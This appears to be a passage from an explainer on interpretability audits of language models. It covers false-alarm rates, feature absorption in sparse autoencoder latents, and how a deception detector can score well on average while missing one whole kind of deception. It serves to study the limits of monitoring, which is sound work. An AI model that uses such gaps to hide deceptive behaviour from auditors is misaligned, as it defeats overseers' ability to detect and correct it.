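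False alarms make this harder. A detector that fires wrongly on one text in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms in a million texts, and the auditor would have to examine each one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also lower the detector's sensitivity.

Average sensitivity can also hide systematic gaps. Absorption, for example, made the latent for words that start with S miss "short". A detector for deception could work on 90% of test cases and fail on every case of one kind. The test cases therefore have to cover the kinds of deception that matter and resemble what the model would really do, which is difficult if nobody has seen the model deceive.

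An auditor has no test cases for a concept that nobody has specified, and so cannot measure how sensitive the search is to it. A search that finds nothing therefore puts no upper limit on how often the concept is active.
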